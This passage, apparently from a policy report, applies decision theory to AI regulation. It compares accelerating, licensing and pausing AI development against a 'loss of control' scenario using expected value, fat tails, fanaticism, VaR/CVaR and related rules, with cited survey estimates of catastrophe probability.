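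If p is 10% and the other scenarios are equally likely, Accelerate is equivalent to an 86.7% chance of the best result, Licence to 92.1% and Moratorium to 89.8%. Licence therefore ranks first, Moratorium second and Accelerate third, which is also their order by expected value (13.5, −12.5 and −46).

According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal scale this procedure needs had any normative significance. On their view, an L of 1,000 describes which gambles a government would accept, but it doesn't mean that extinction is morally ten times as bad as the best result is good.

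Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage, in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result in some scenario, that result should not affect the choice between them. Anyone who obeys all his axioms chooses as if they had a utility for every result and a probability for every scenario. This approach seems to suit deep uncertainty because it requires no records of past catastrophes, but the probabilities are the person's own, and the axioms do not determine which ones are reasonable.

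People also break the axioms. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes the classic experiment with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they are given, which would make sense only if the second urn were less than half red and also less than half blue.

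The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a theory of how people should decide from its use in economics as a theory of how they do decide. The experiment is direct evidence against only the second. Farber thinks the preference for the known urn may be a mistake in the laboratory but reasonable elsewhere. If two models of a real situation have completely different implications, the situation may not fit either model.

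### Where the choice changes

Suppose Safe, Rivalry and Plateau share the remaining probability, 1 − p, equally. The expected values are then:

- Accelerate: 60(1 − p) − pL
- Licence: 48.3(1 − p) − 0.3pL
- Moratorium: −8.3(1 − p) − 0.05pL

Compared with Licence, Accelerate is 11.7 better on average if control holds and 0.7L worse if it fails. Their expected values are equal when the odds of Loss of control, p/(1 − p), are 11.7 divided by 0.7L, or 16.7/L. Licence is 56.7 better than Moratorium if control holds and 0.25L worse if it fails, so their expected values are equal at odds of 226.7/L.

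At L = 1,000, the choice switches from Accelerate to Licence at p = 1.6% and from Licence to Moratorium at 18.5%, the same crossing points as in the info-gap analysis. At L = 1,000,000, Moratorium has the highest expected value once p exceeds about 0.023%. Multiplying L by ten has the same effect as multiplying the odds by ten.

Under maximin, the government switched from Licence to Moratorium when L passed about 133, and under minimax regret when it passed 400, regardless of the probabilities. A government maximizing expected value would switch at those points only if p were about 63% and 36%, respectively. A government that uses either rule because it doubts the probability estimates may therefore act as if Loss of control were much more likely than most forecasters think.

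How the other three scenarios divide the remaining probability matters less. Moratorium would overtake Licence at odds of 40/L if Plateau took all of it and at 360/L if Rivalry did. These odds differ by a factor of nine, while people disagree about p and L by factors of a thousand or more. When p is small, the choice depends almost entirely on p multiplied by L, and these are the two least certain numbers in the table.

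L also expresses a tolerance for risk, so when L is large, Moratorium maximizes expected value if p is more than about 2.3 times the chance of total loss that the government would accept in exchange for the best result.

### Current estimates of the probability

Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from the computer scientists Yann LeCun (below 0.01%) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%), among others. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by the mathematician Klainerman, collects statements by researchers who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI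 reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Surveys give lower typical estimates but a similar spread. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports answers from 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. He doubts that these answers are independent judgements, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

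*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the probability that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert's probability is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

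The table treats each figure as p.

| Estimate | p | Choice at L = 1,000 | Choice at L = 1,000,000 | Moratorium wins once L passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (upper limit) | 0.01% | Accelerate | Licence | 2.27 million |
| Median expert, slow progress | 2% | Licence | Moratorium | 11,100 |
| Median AI researcher | 5% | Licence | Moratorium | 4,300 |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 10% | Licence | Moratorium | 2,040 |
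| Mean of AI researchers | 16.2% | Licence | Moratorium | 1,170 |
| Irving | 50% | Moratorium | Moratorium | 227 |
| Williams | 70% | Moratorium | Moratorium | 97 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | Moratorium | Moratorium | 0.2 |

At L = 1,000, the two ends of the range lead to opposite policies, and all the survey figures lead to Licence. At L = 1,000,000, every estimate except LeCun's leads to Moratorium. At L = 100 million, the value for a government that tolerates one chance in a million, Moratorium has the higher expected value if p is above about one in 440,000. People may therefore choose the same policy even when their estimates of p differ by a factor of eight, from 2% to 16%, and may choose different policies when they differ only on L.

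These figures don't all measure the same event, and humanity may recover from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of its people but not from extinction. The forecasts also depend on what the forecasters expect governments to do. Williams's 70% assumes something like Accelerate, under which the chance of total loss equals p. Under Licence, the chance is only 0.3p. If a forecaster who says 10% expects regulation like Licence, the forecast therefore implies that p is 33%, and the choice at L = 1,000 becomes Moratorium.

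A government needs to know what difference a policy would make, and the Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios come closer to showing that. But the gap between 2% and 10% does not estimate the effect of a policy of slowing down, because experts may think of a slow world as one where advanced AI turned out to be hard to build. Such a world would be safer for reasons that no policy can reproduce.

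The choice of policy can also depend on whether we use the mean or the median of the researchers' answers. At L = 2,000, their median of 5% leads to Licence and their mean of 16.2% leads to Moratorium. Expected value is linear in p, so someone who thinks that each of several probabilities might be right should use their mean. However, a few very high answers can raise the mean a great deal, and using it gives those answers the same credibility as the rest.

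Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of guessed probabilities of catastrophe in policy, and the economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number. Reviews of experiments cannot easily replace these guesses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers 19 experimental studies, but its verdict of "weakly plausible" is explicitly not a probability. It means that the evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is small.

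Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, attribute part of the difficulty to events that nobody has imagined, because analysts cannot assign a probability or a loss to them. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

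This would probably improve estimates for disasters that damage property or infrastructure. It would help less with the largest values of L. Underwriters can estimate the cost of closing central Atlanta, but the value of L for human extinction depends on what risks people are willing to take.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

When L itself is uncertain, the calculation uses its mean, which may depend almost entirely on very unlikely values. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008; journal version 2009) proved that in some problems of this kind the mean has no finite value. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

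1. Start with a thin tail. Suppose future consumption is uncertain and its logarithm follows a bell curve whose spread is known. Severe losses are then rare, and each further halving of consumption is less likely than the one before by an ever larger factor.
2. Make the spread unknown. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the bell curves that fit the data produces a fat tail, in which extreme losses become less likely only slowly. The factor between one halving and the next now shrinks towards 1. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.
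3. Value the losses. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. Economists often assume that each halving of consumption multiplies this marginal utility by a fixed number, such as four. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility then grows without limit.
4. Multiply and add. If each halving were five times less likely than the last and quadrupled marginal utility, each step would contribute 4/5 as much as the one before, and the sum would be finite. If each halving were only three times less likely, each step would contribute 4/3 as much, and the sum would have no limit. With a fat tail, the probability factor eventually falls below four, or below any other fixed number, so the sum always diverges.

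Read literally, Weitzman's result means that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little extra consumption for a future that might be catastrophic. He avoided an infinite answer by adding a limit that reflects how much people value avoiding the end of civilization. But as that limit rises, the amount people should sacrifice rises without bound, so the answer depends on a number that nobody knows how to set. He concluded that this effect can easily outweigh that of the discount rate, which economists had treated as the main issue in climate policy.

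The choice can also depend on the limit an analyst sets on the catastrophic loss L. Suppose p is 1%, so that Moratorium wins if the mean of L is above 22,440. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that L is 1,000, a 16% chance that it is 10,000, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss five times less likely. If the analyst counts every loss above a million as a million, the mean is 13,600 and the government chooses Licence. If the limit is ten million, the mean is 28,000 and the government chooses Moratorium, although the chance that L is at least ten million is only 0.16%.

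Without any limit, the mean is infinite, so all three policies have an expected value of minus infinity and the formula cannot rank them. The government could still compare the policies scenario by scenario and average the differences, but Moratorium would then rank first however small p was.

### Nordhaus and Millner on the theorem

The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) accepted that standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down under Weitzman's assumptions but argued that this happens only if the tail is fat enough and people are averse enough to risk at extremely low consumption. He found the second condition especially implausible. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, a society should pay almost any price to remove even an infinitesimal chance of a lethal asteroid, which no society does.

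Nordhaus criticized the theorem, and Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). In a later symposium that included Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular form he had given them.

His basic idea still holds despite Nordhaus's objection, because a finite answer can depend heavily on the tail. Nordhaus himself has compared carbon emissions to "planetary roulette" and recommended paying an insurance premium against the worst outcomes. According to Farber, Nordhaus admits that it is hard to work out how large the premium should be.

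In *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, Antony Millner (2013) grouped critics of Weitzman's theorem into those who said it was irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis of climate policy, those who denied that the tails were fat, and those who rejected the utility function. He found that the first two objections were valid for Weitzman's original model but that an extended model could meet them. The third objection held up, but it raised the harder question of how a society should value a catastrophe. Millner showed that some standard ways of combining people's welfare make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely bad for each person. The usual formulas also work poorly for catastrophes that change the size of the population, such as extinction.

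In the running example, the government therefore cannot leave L to the statisticians, because a limit on L is a judgement about how bad the worst outcome could be. When the tail is fat, the choice of policy depends on that judgement.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Even with a finite L, maximizing expected value can lead to choices that most people find absurd. With an L of one trillion, the government chooses Moratorium if the chance of Loss of control is above about one in 4.4 billion. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, however small, there is some prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the sure gain.

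Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) develops an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's into a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return the next day with something much more valuable. Pascal does not believe him. But if he thinks there is even one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger is honest, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the promise is worth more than a quadrillion wallets. The mugger can always raise the promise, because a large promise is as easy to make as a small one.

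Someone could influence the government in the same way by arguing for a very large L, or in the other direction by arguing for a very large gain. If an enthusiast persuades the government that Accelerate would be worth a trillion in Safe, and L is also a trillion, Accelerate wins whenever p is below about 26%. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have both built models of AI that set large possible gains against a risk of extinction.

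Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that avoiding fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences. A simplified version of their argument starts with a dying person who is certain of one more year of life. They can swap this for a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems well worth it. They can then keep swapping, each time for a life ten times as long at 0.999 times the previous probability. Each swap looks as good as the first, but after 50,000 swaps they have less than one chance in a sextillion (10²¹) of surviving at all.

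The person can respond in three ways. They can accept every swap and end up with almost no chance of living, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. They can refuse a swap, turning down an enormously longer life to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which is timidity. Or they can approve of every swap and still prefer the sure year to the final gamble, which violates transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these unattractive features.

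Hayden Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* that recklessness is the least bad option. One of his arguments is that if there is a limit to how much the total value in the world can matter, the importance of saving a life today depends on how close the total already is to that limit. Before deciding whether to take a gamble, a person might then need to study how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, even though the choice cannot affect them.

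In another of Wilkinson's arguments, a person who rejects fanaticism knows that they would prefer a particular gamble whatever they learned about some remote matter, yet does not prefer it before they learn it. Wilkinson does not deny that fanaticism seems wrong, but he thinks that rejecting it requires giving up principles that are even harder to give up.

### Putting a limit on utility

The most common way to avoid fanaticism within expected utility theory is to assume that utility has an upper and a lower limit. If no loss can be worse than a million units of utility, a one-in-a-billion chance of loss can never lower expected utility by more than 0.001 units, and the mugger can no longer make up for a tiny probability by promising more. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms already imply such limits. The dismal theorem also fails if utility cannot fall below a fixed level.

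A bounded loss scale has a drawback when comparing the largest losses. Suppose a government scores a disaster that kills N billion people by the formula 1 − e^(−N), so that no disaster can score worse than 1. Four billion deaths score 0.982, and eight billion score 0.9997. A government minimizing its expected score would be indifferent between the certain death of four billion people and a gamble with a 98.2% chance of killing eight billion and a 1.8% chance of killing nobody. The gamble has almost twice as many expected deaths and would very probably end nearly all human life, but the second four billion deaths add only 0.018 to the score.

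A higher limit would move the problem to larger losses without removing it. Even with a maximum L of a trillion, a probability of one in a billion is enough to select Moratorium. If the limit is far above any loss that could really happen, the government's choices will be almost the same as with no limit, and the axioms do not determine how low the limit should be.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

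Another proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this in the early eighteenth century, and the naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who has defended the approach recently, sets his threshold at about one in two quadrillion.

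Under Buffon's threshold, a government that accepts LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would ignore Loss of control and choose Accelerate, even if L were a trillion. At a probability of 0.011%, it would choose Moratorium for the same L. A policy should not reverse because of such a small change in a rough estimate.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. If Loss of control has a probability of 0.5% and the analyst splits it into 100 equally likely variants, each has a probability of 0.005%, which is below Buffon's threshold. The government would then ignore every variant, and so the whole risk. Small risks add up over time. A country that takes 10,000 independent decisions, each with one chance in 10,000 of a fatal disaster, has a 63% chance of suffering at least one.

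Public bodies can apply an even stricter threshold by accident. American guidance on cost-benefit analysis covers risks that agencies can quantify, but Farber complains that it gives them little help with the others. An agency that leaves out a catastrophe because nobody can estimate its probability decides as if that probability were zero.

### Why a risk of several per cent is different

Pascal's mugging depends on a probability so small that the size of the promised payoff decides the result. When the risk is several per cent, ordinary values of L are enough to change which policy has the highest expected value. If p is 5%, Licence beats Accelerate once L passes 317, and Moratorium beats Licence once L passes about 4,300. A government has an L above 317 if it would refuse a gamble with a 24% chance of total loss and a 76% chance of the best result, and an L above about 4,300 if it would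 refuse one with a 2.3% chance of total loss and a 97.7% chance of the best result. Many people who reject fanaticism would refuse both gambles.

Bounding utility or ignoring probabilities below a threshold therefore makes little difference when the probability of catastrophe is 5%. That probability is 500 times Buffon's threshold, and a limit on L would have to be below about 4,300 to prevent the choice of Moratorium. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still support strict regulation of AI, and someone who opposes the regulation has to dispute the 5%, the value of L or the claimed effect of the policy.

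Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case without giving any weight to future generations. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

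Governments already spend money on risks of this size. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, a round figure somewhat below those that American agencies use, cutting each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.9% is worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million people. The risk estimates are speculative, especially for AI, but Shulman and Thornley point out that they don't have to be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. They also think the argument from future generations goes too far, since it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which democratic governments could not impose.

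How much a policy changes the risk matters as well as the total risk. A policy can face a 5% risk and still be close to a Pascal case if it changes that risk by only one part in a billion. In the running example the effects are large, since Licence removes 70% of the chance of total loss and Moratorium removes 95%. But a small country that signs a treaty alone, or a regulator whose rules most developers can avoid, may change the risk very little. The case for action then rests on multiplying a tiny difference by a very large L, and the objections to fanaticism apply again.

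## Rules that give the worst outcomes separate treatment

A 2% chance of total loss counts for 2% of that loss under expected value, but it can decide the choice by itself under maximin. Several rules between these two use probabilities but score the tail, meaning the worst few per cent of outcomes, separately. The two most common measures of the tail come from banking and insurance, where firms need to know how much they could lose in a bad period.

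### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the payoff at a chosen low percentile. At the 5% level, it is the lowest payoff for which the chance of getting that much or less is at least 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average payoff over the worst 5% of cases. Banks usually quote both as losses, but here they are payoffs, so a higher figure is better.

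Suppose p, the probability of Loss of control, is 2% and L is 1,000, while Safe, Rivalry and Plateau share the other 98% equally. The tail measures require each chance outcome to be listed separately, because averaging would hide the possibility of total loss. Under Licence, for example, the average payoff in Loss of control is −300, but the 2% splits into a 0.6% chance of total loss and a 1.4% chance of a payoff of 0.

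| Option | Chance of total loss | VaR (5th percentile) | CVaR (worst 5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2% | 20 | −388 | 38.8 |
| Licence | 0.6% | 15 | −111 | 41.4 |
| Moratorium | 0.1% | −40 | −59 | −9.2 |

Each of the last three columns has a different winner: Accelerate for VaR, Moratorium for CVaR and Licence for expected value.

Accelerate's worst outcome is total loss, with a probability of 2%. Its next worst is Plateau, with a probability of 32.7% and a payoff of 20. The 5th percentile falls in Plateau, so the VaR is 20. The worst 5% of cases contains 2 percentage points of total loss and 3 of Plateau, so Accelerate's CVaR is (2 × −1,000 + 3 × 20) / 5 = −388. The average includes only part of Plateau's probability, a step that the talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* calls splitting the atom.

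### Why a percentile is ordinal

As long as total loss under Accelerate has a probability below 5%, the policy's VaR is 20 whether L is 100 or a trillion.

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) prove in *One axiom to rule them all* that this insensitivity defines percentiles. Rescaling every payoff by a continuous function that never reverses their order, then taking the percentile, gives the same number as taking the percentile first and then rescaling it. Among measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the payoffs, only percentiles have this property for every such function. VaR therefore combines ordinal information about the payoffs with cardinal information about their probabilities.

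CVaR fails the test because it is an average. In the running example it equals 12 − 0.4L for Accelerate, 9 − 0.12L for Licence and −39.2 − 0.02L for Moratorium, provided L is above 40. Changing L from 1,000 to 45 does not change the order of the outcomes, since total loss is still just below the −40 in Rivalry. The VaR figures stay the same, but the CVaR figures become −6, 3.6 and −40.1, and Licence replaces Moratorium as the winner. The government switches to Moratorium once L passes 482 under CVaR, compared with about 11,100 under expected value at the same p.

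The gap arises because CVaR over the worst 5% weights a rare total loss at 20 times its probability. CVaR is therefore at least as vulnerable to fanaticism as expected value, since a large enough L can outweigh any small probability.

### What a percentile leaves out

VaR responds to probabilities, but in jumps. If p rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, Accelerate's VaR at L = 1,000 falls from 20 to −1,000 and the government switches to Licence. It switches to Moratorium when p passes 16.7%, because the chance of total loss under Licence then exceeds 5%. Changing the percentile can also change the choice. At p = 2%, the government chooses Licence if it uses the 1st percentile and Moratorium if it uses the 0.5th.

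VaR resembles ignoring probabilities below a threshold, but it has the advantage that splitting Loss of control into a hundred variants cannot make the risk disappear. This is because VaR adds up the probability of all the bad outcomes before applying the cut-off.

Reviewing projects separately can hide a risk when the measure is VaR. Suppose a ministry reviews two independent projects, each with a 4% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise no gain or loss. Each project has a VaR of 0, but together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is −1,000. CVaR is −800 for each project and −1,032 for the pair, which is a smaller loss than the separate figures' sum of −1,600. Under CVaR, the combined risk is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. This property is part of the definition of a coherent risk measure, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*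 lists coherence among the advantages of CVaR over VaR.

Percentiles have an advantage when nobody can bound L. Bellini and Liebrich (2026) point out in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* that percentiles exist even for outcomes whose mean is infinite, while expected shortfall does not. Under the fat tail in Weitzman's theorem, a government using CVaR would find all three policies infinitely bad, as it would with expected value. A government using VaR would still get an answer, because VaR ignores the part of the tail that makes the mean infinite.

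Bellini and Liebrich study a more flexible version, in which the percentile depends on the size of the loss. The government might use the 5th percentile for ordinary payoffs but a 1% limit for any payoff below −100. Accelerate scores −1,000, because its 2% chance of total loss exceeds the 1% limit. Licence scores 15 and Moratorium −40, so Licence wins. With a limit of 0.5%, Licence also exceeds the limit and Moratorium wins. Under either limit, the choice is the same for every L above 100, so the size of a loss matters only through the band it falls in.

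Banks can check a VaR figure by counting how often their losses exceed it, and Bellini and Liebrich describe similar tests for the flexible version. A government cannot do this for a loss that can happen only once, because it has no record of repeated losses to count.

### Safety first and limited degree of confidence

CVaR alone ignores everything outside the worst 5%, including the gains that make Accelerate and Licence attractive. Two rules combine the tail with expected value.

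Under safety first, the decision-maker maximizes expected value but rules out any option whose tail is too bad. An older form of the rule limits the probability of a payoff below some critical level. A newer form sets a floor for CVaR:

maximize E(a) among options with CVaR(a) ≥ floor

E(a) is the expected value of option a. At p = 2% and L = 1,000, a floor of −150 excludes only Accelerate, and the government chooses Licence for its higher expected value. A floor of −100 also excludes Licence, so the government chooses Moratorium. No option meets a floor of −50.

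Under limited degree of confidence, the decision-maker takes a weighted average instead:

score(a) = β × E(a) + (1 − β) × CVaR(a)

The weight β, between 0 and 1, expresses confidence in the probabilities. The rule maximises expected value at β = 1 and depends only on the tail at β = 0. The government chooses Licence if β is above about 0.51 and Moratorium if it is below that.

Earlier versions of this rule used the single worst payoff in place of CVaR. With the chance outcomes listed separately, every policy's worst payoff is −L, so that term would be the same for all three. The ranking would then depend only on expected value at any β above 0, and the rule would give no extra protection to a government with little confidence in its probabilities.

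### A climate model with an uncertain threshold

The most detailed test of these rules concerns a loss that nobody can reverse. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, modified DICE, the economic model of climate change behind the info-gap comparison by Hall and colleagues, to include the same kind of threshold, beyond which the North Atlantic ocean circulation shuts down for good. They varied four quantities:

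- how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles
- how fast the economy's carbon emissions per unit of output fall at the start
- how much damage a shutdown would do
- whether the circulation responds to warming at all, which they treated as a coin toss.

Taking eleven values for each of the first three and two for the last gave 2,662 equally likely combinations.

The researchers first considered combining expected utility with the worst case, but the worst case did not converge. The estimates of warming and of shutdown damage both include very high values with low probabilities, so the most extreme sample tends to become more extreme as the analyst draws more, with no apparent upper limit. The strategy that does best in the worst case therefore depends on the number of samples. A worst-case rule also considers only one outcome, and improving that outcome may do nothing for the second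 worst.

McInerney and colleagues therefore used CVaR over the worst 1% of combinations, an average of about 27 cases. This average converges as the number of samples increases, but only because the model assigns definite probabilities to the tail. They describe their figures for shutdown damage as subjective estimates.

The possible shutdown barely changed the policy that maximized expected utility, in which emission cuts rose from about 15% in 2015 to 40% in 2100. In the policy that maximized only the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, cuts rose from more than 20% in 2015 to about 80% in 2100 and reached 100% around 2135.

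They then measured how much expected utility is lost by protecting against the worst cases. On a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best results of making no cuts at all, the strategies they compared had expected utilities between 86 and 89, while their averages over the worst 1% of cases ranged from 45 to 65. Much of the improvement in the worst cases therefore required only a small loss of expected utility. Beyond a certain point, however, a small further improvement required a large loss, so a decision-maker might well stop just before that point.

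The safety-first and limited-degree-of-confidence rules traced the same curve. For example, a floor of 62 and a weight of 0.8 on expected utility led to almost identical emission cuts. For this problem, the rules differ mainly in whether the user sets a minimum or a weight, and a minimum is probably easier for an official to explain.

The worst cases in the study came mainly from high values for warming, and the shutdown contributed less. The shutdown's damage averaged 1.5% of world output, which is far from extinction, so the finding that protection costs little may not hold for much larger losses. McInerney and colleagues take no position on which rule is best and see the analyst's job as showing the trade-offs.

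### A lake and three water systems

An earlier study with a simpler threshold, Lempert and Collins's *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007), simulated a lake that can take some pollution each year but may abruptly turn eutrophic (choked with algae) if pollution passes an unknown level. The change may be irreversible. The online guide *The Lake Problem* credits a 2003 article by Garry Peterson, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock with showing that people who maximize expected utility can cause a lake to collapse repeatedly when they are unsure of the threshold.

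Lempert and Collins compared the best strategy by expected utility, a precautionary strategy and three approaches to robustness. The first approach gives up some expected performance to be less sensitive to the assumptions, much as limited degree of confidence does, except that it uses regret for the worst-case term. The second favors strategies that perform well enough over many futures, and the third favors keeping options open. Similar strategies were the most robust under all three. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the expected-utility one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the list of options is rich enough. The second condition is hard to meet in AI policy, because with only three policies to choose from, there may be none that does slightly worse on average but much better in the worst cases.

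The rules do not always agree. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared ten measures on real and hypothetical water systems: Adelaide's water supply, the management of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on a river modelled on the Dutch Waal. They break each measure into three steps, in which an analyst decides whether to use raw results, regrets or pass marks, then which scenarios to count, then how to combine the results. The last step most affected whether two measures agreed.

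The table gives the percentage of pairs of options that two measures ranked the same way. From left to right, the problems are Adelaide's supply, Como's floods, Como's irrigation, and damage and deaths on the Dutch river.

| Measures compared | Supply | Floods | Irrigation | Damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and the average with equal probabilities | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
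| Minimax regret and the same average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and shortfalls below an option's own median | 41% | 98% | 15% | 85% | 78% |

The first two rows suggest that the choice of rule often matters little, but Adelaide is the exception for maximin. Many of its 72 options did not meet demand in any year of the worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal. Maximin also ranks the three AI policies as equal when each can end in total loss.

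The measure in the third row adds up how far an option falls below its own median in the worse half of scenarios. An option with uniformly poor results does well because it never falls far below its median. A rule can therefore treat the tail separately without measuring how bad it is. CVaR avoids this problem because it averages the tail payoffs themselves.

### Farber's α-precautionary principle

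The rules so far need one set of probabilities. The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed a rule for cases where experts have several models and cannot say how likely each is to be right. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, calls it the α-precautionary principle. The decision-maker calculates the expected harm under the most pessimistic plausible model, H(worst), and under the most optimistic, H(best). The cost of an option is then:

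α × H(worst) + (1 − α) × H(best)

At α = 1, only the worst model counts, as in maximin. A lower α gives some weight to a good result, so the rule also guards against losing large benefits.

Farber defends the principle partly because politicians and the public can understand the judgements it requires. An official must decide what the best and worst cases worth considering are, and how optimistic or pessimistic the government should be in balancing them. An oversight agency could also set a standard α so that departments do not differ in their pessimism by accident.

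For climate change, Farber first sets α, the weight on the worst case, at 0.5. The worst case costs $1 trillion and the best case does no harm, so the government should pay up to $500 billion to remove the risk. In a second calculation, α is only 0.01, the best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming, and the worst case is a collapse that costs $1,000 trillion. The government should still pay about $9 trillion. The recommended spending rose eighteen-fold even though the weight on the worst case fell fifty-fold, so the choice of worst case matters more here than the degree of pessimism.

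Farber handles fat tails by cutting them off at a plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to compensate. This is a problem for the method because someone still has to decide where to make the cut.

Farber treats nanotechnology differently. Its possible benefits are very large, and he thinks the principle would probably not justify blocking research. He recommends studying the health effects and restricting public exposure until more is known, which is closer to Licence than to Moratorium.

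In the running example, suppose the models' estimates of p range from 0 to 10%. Every policy's expected value falls linearly as p rises, so giving the 10% end weight α and the 0% end weight 1 − α has the same result as using a single p of α × 10%. The principle doesn't require a probability, but choosing α here is equivalent to choosing one. At L = 1,000, the government chooses Accelerate if α is below about 0.16 and Licence if it is higher.

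The rule gives very different results if the official compares each policy's single best and worst outcomes instead of models. Every policy can end in −L, so the worst cases are equal and don't affect the ranking. The best cases are 100, 80 and 10, so the rule chooses Accelerate for every α below 1.

### Risk-weighted utility

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, gives more influence to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. It starts from an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement in turn, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best:

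u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(x) = x², which shrinks the value of improvements that are not certain. For Accelerate at p = 2%, the calculation is:

−1,000 + 0.98² × 1,020 + 0.653² × 40 + 0.327² × 40 = 1.0

Licence scores 20.6 and Moratorium −21.2, so Licence wins, as it does under expected value. Moratorium overtakes Licence once L passes about 5,200, a little under half the threshold under expected value, because squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare loss.

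Fadina and colleagues note that the economist Menahem Yaari's dual utility theory, which weights probabilities in a similar way, amounts to a mixture of percentiles. This lets us compare the rules by how they weight percentiles. VaR puts all the weight on one percentile, CVaR spreads it evenly over the lowest five, and expected value weights every percentile equally. With r(x) = x², the weight declines smoothly from the worst outcome to the best.

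Buchak's theory avoids the arbitrary cutoff at 5%, where an outcome just inside the tail counts fully and one just outside counts for nothing. It violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Buchak accepts this violation because she thinks a rational person may care about how an option's outcomes are spread as well as about each outcome alone. But the theory doesn't specify the function r, and reasonable people may disagree about it as strongly as they do about L.

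### Maxipok as a two-category scale

Bostrom's maxipok is the extreme case of treating the tail separately, because it ranks policies only by their probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. At p = 2%, that probability is 98% under Accelerate, 99.4% under Licence and 99.9% under Moratorium, so Moratorium ranks first.

Bostrom offered the principle as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern. He accepted that the concept of existential risk is less useful without Dichotomy, the sharp division between very good and very bad futures.

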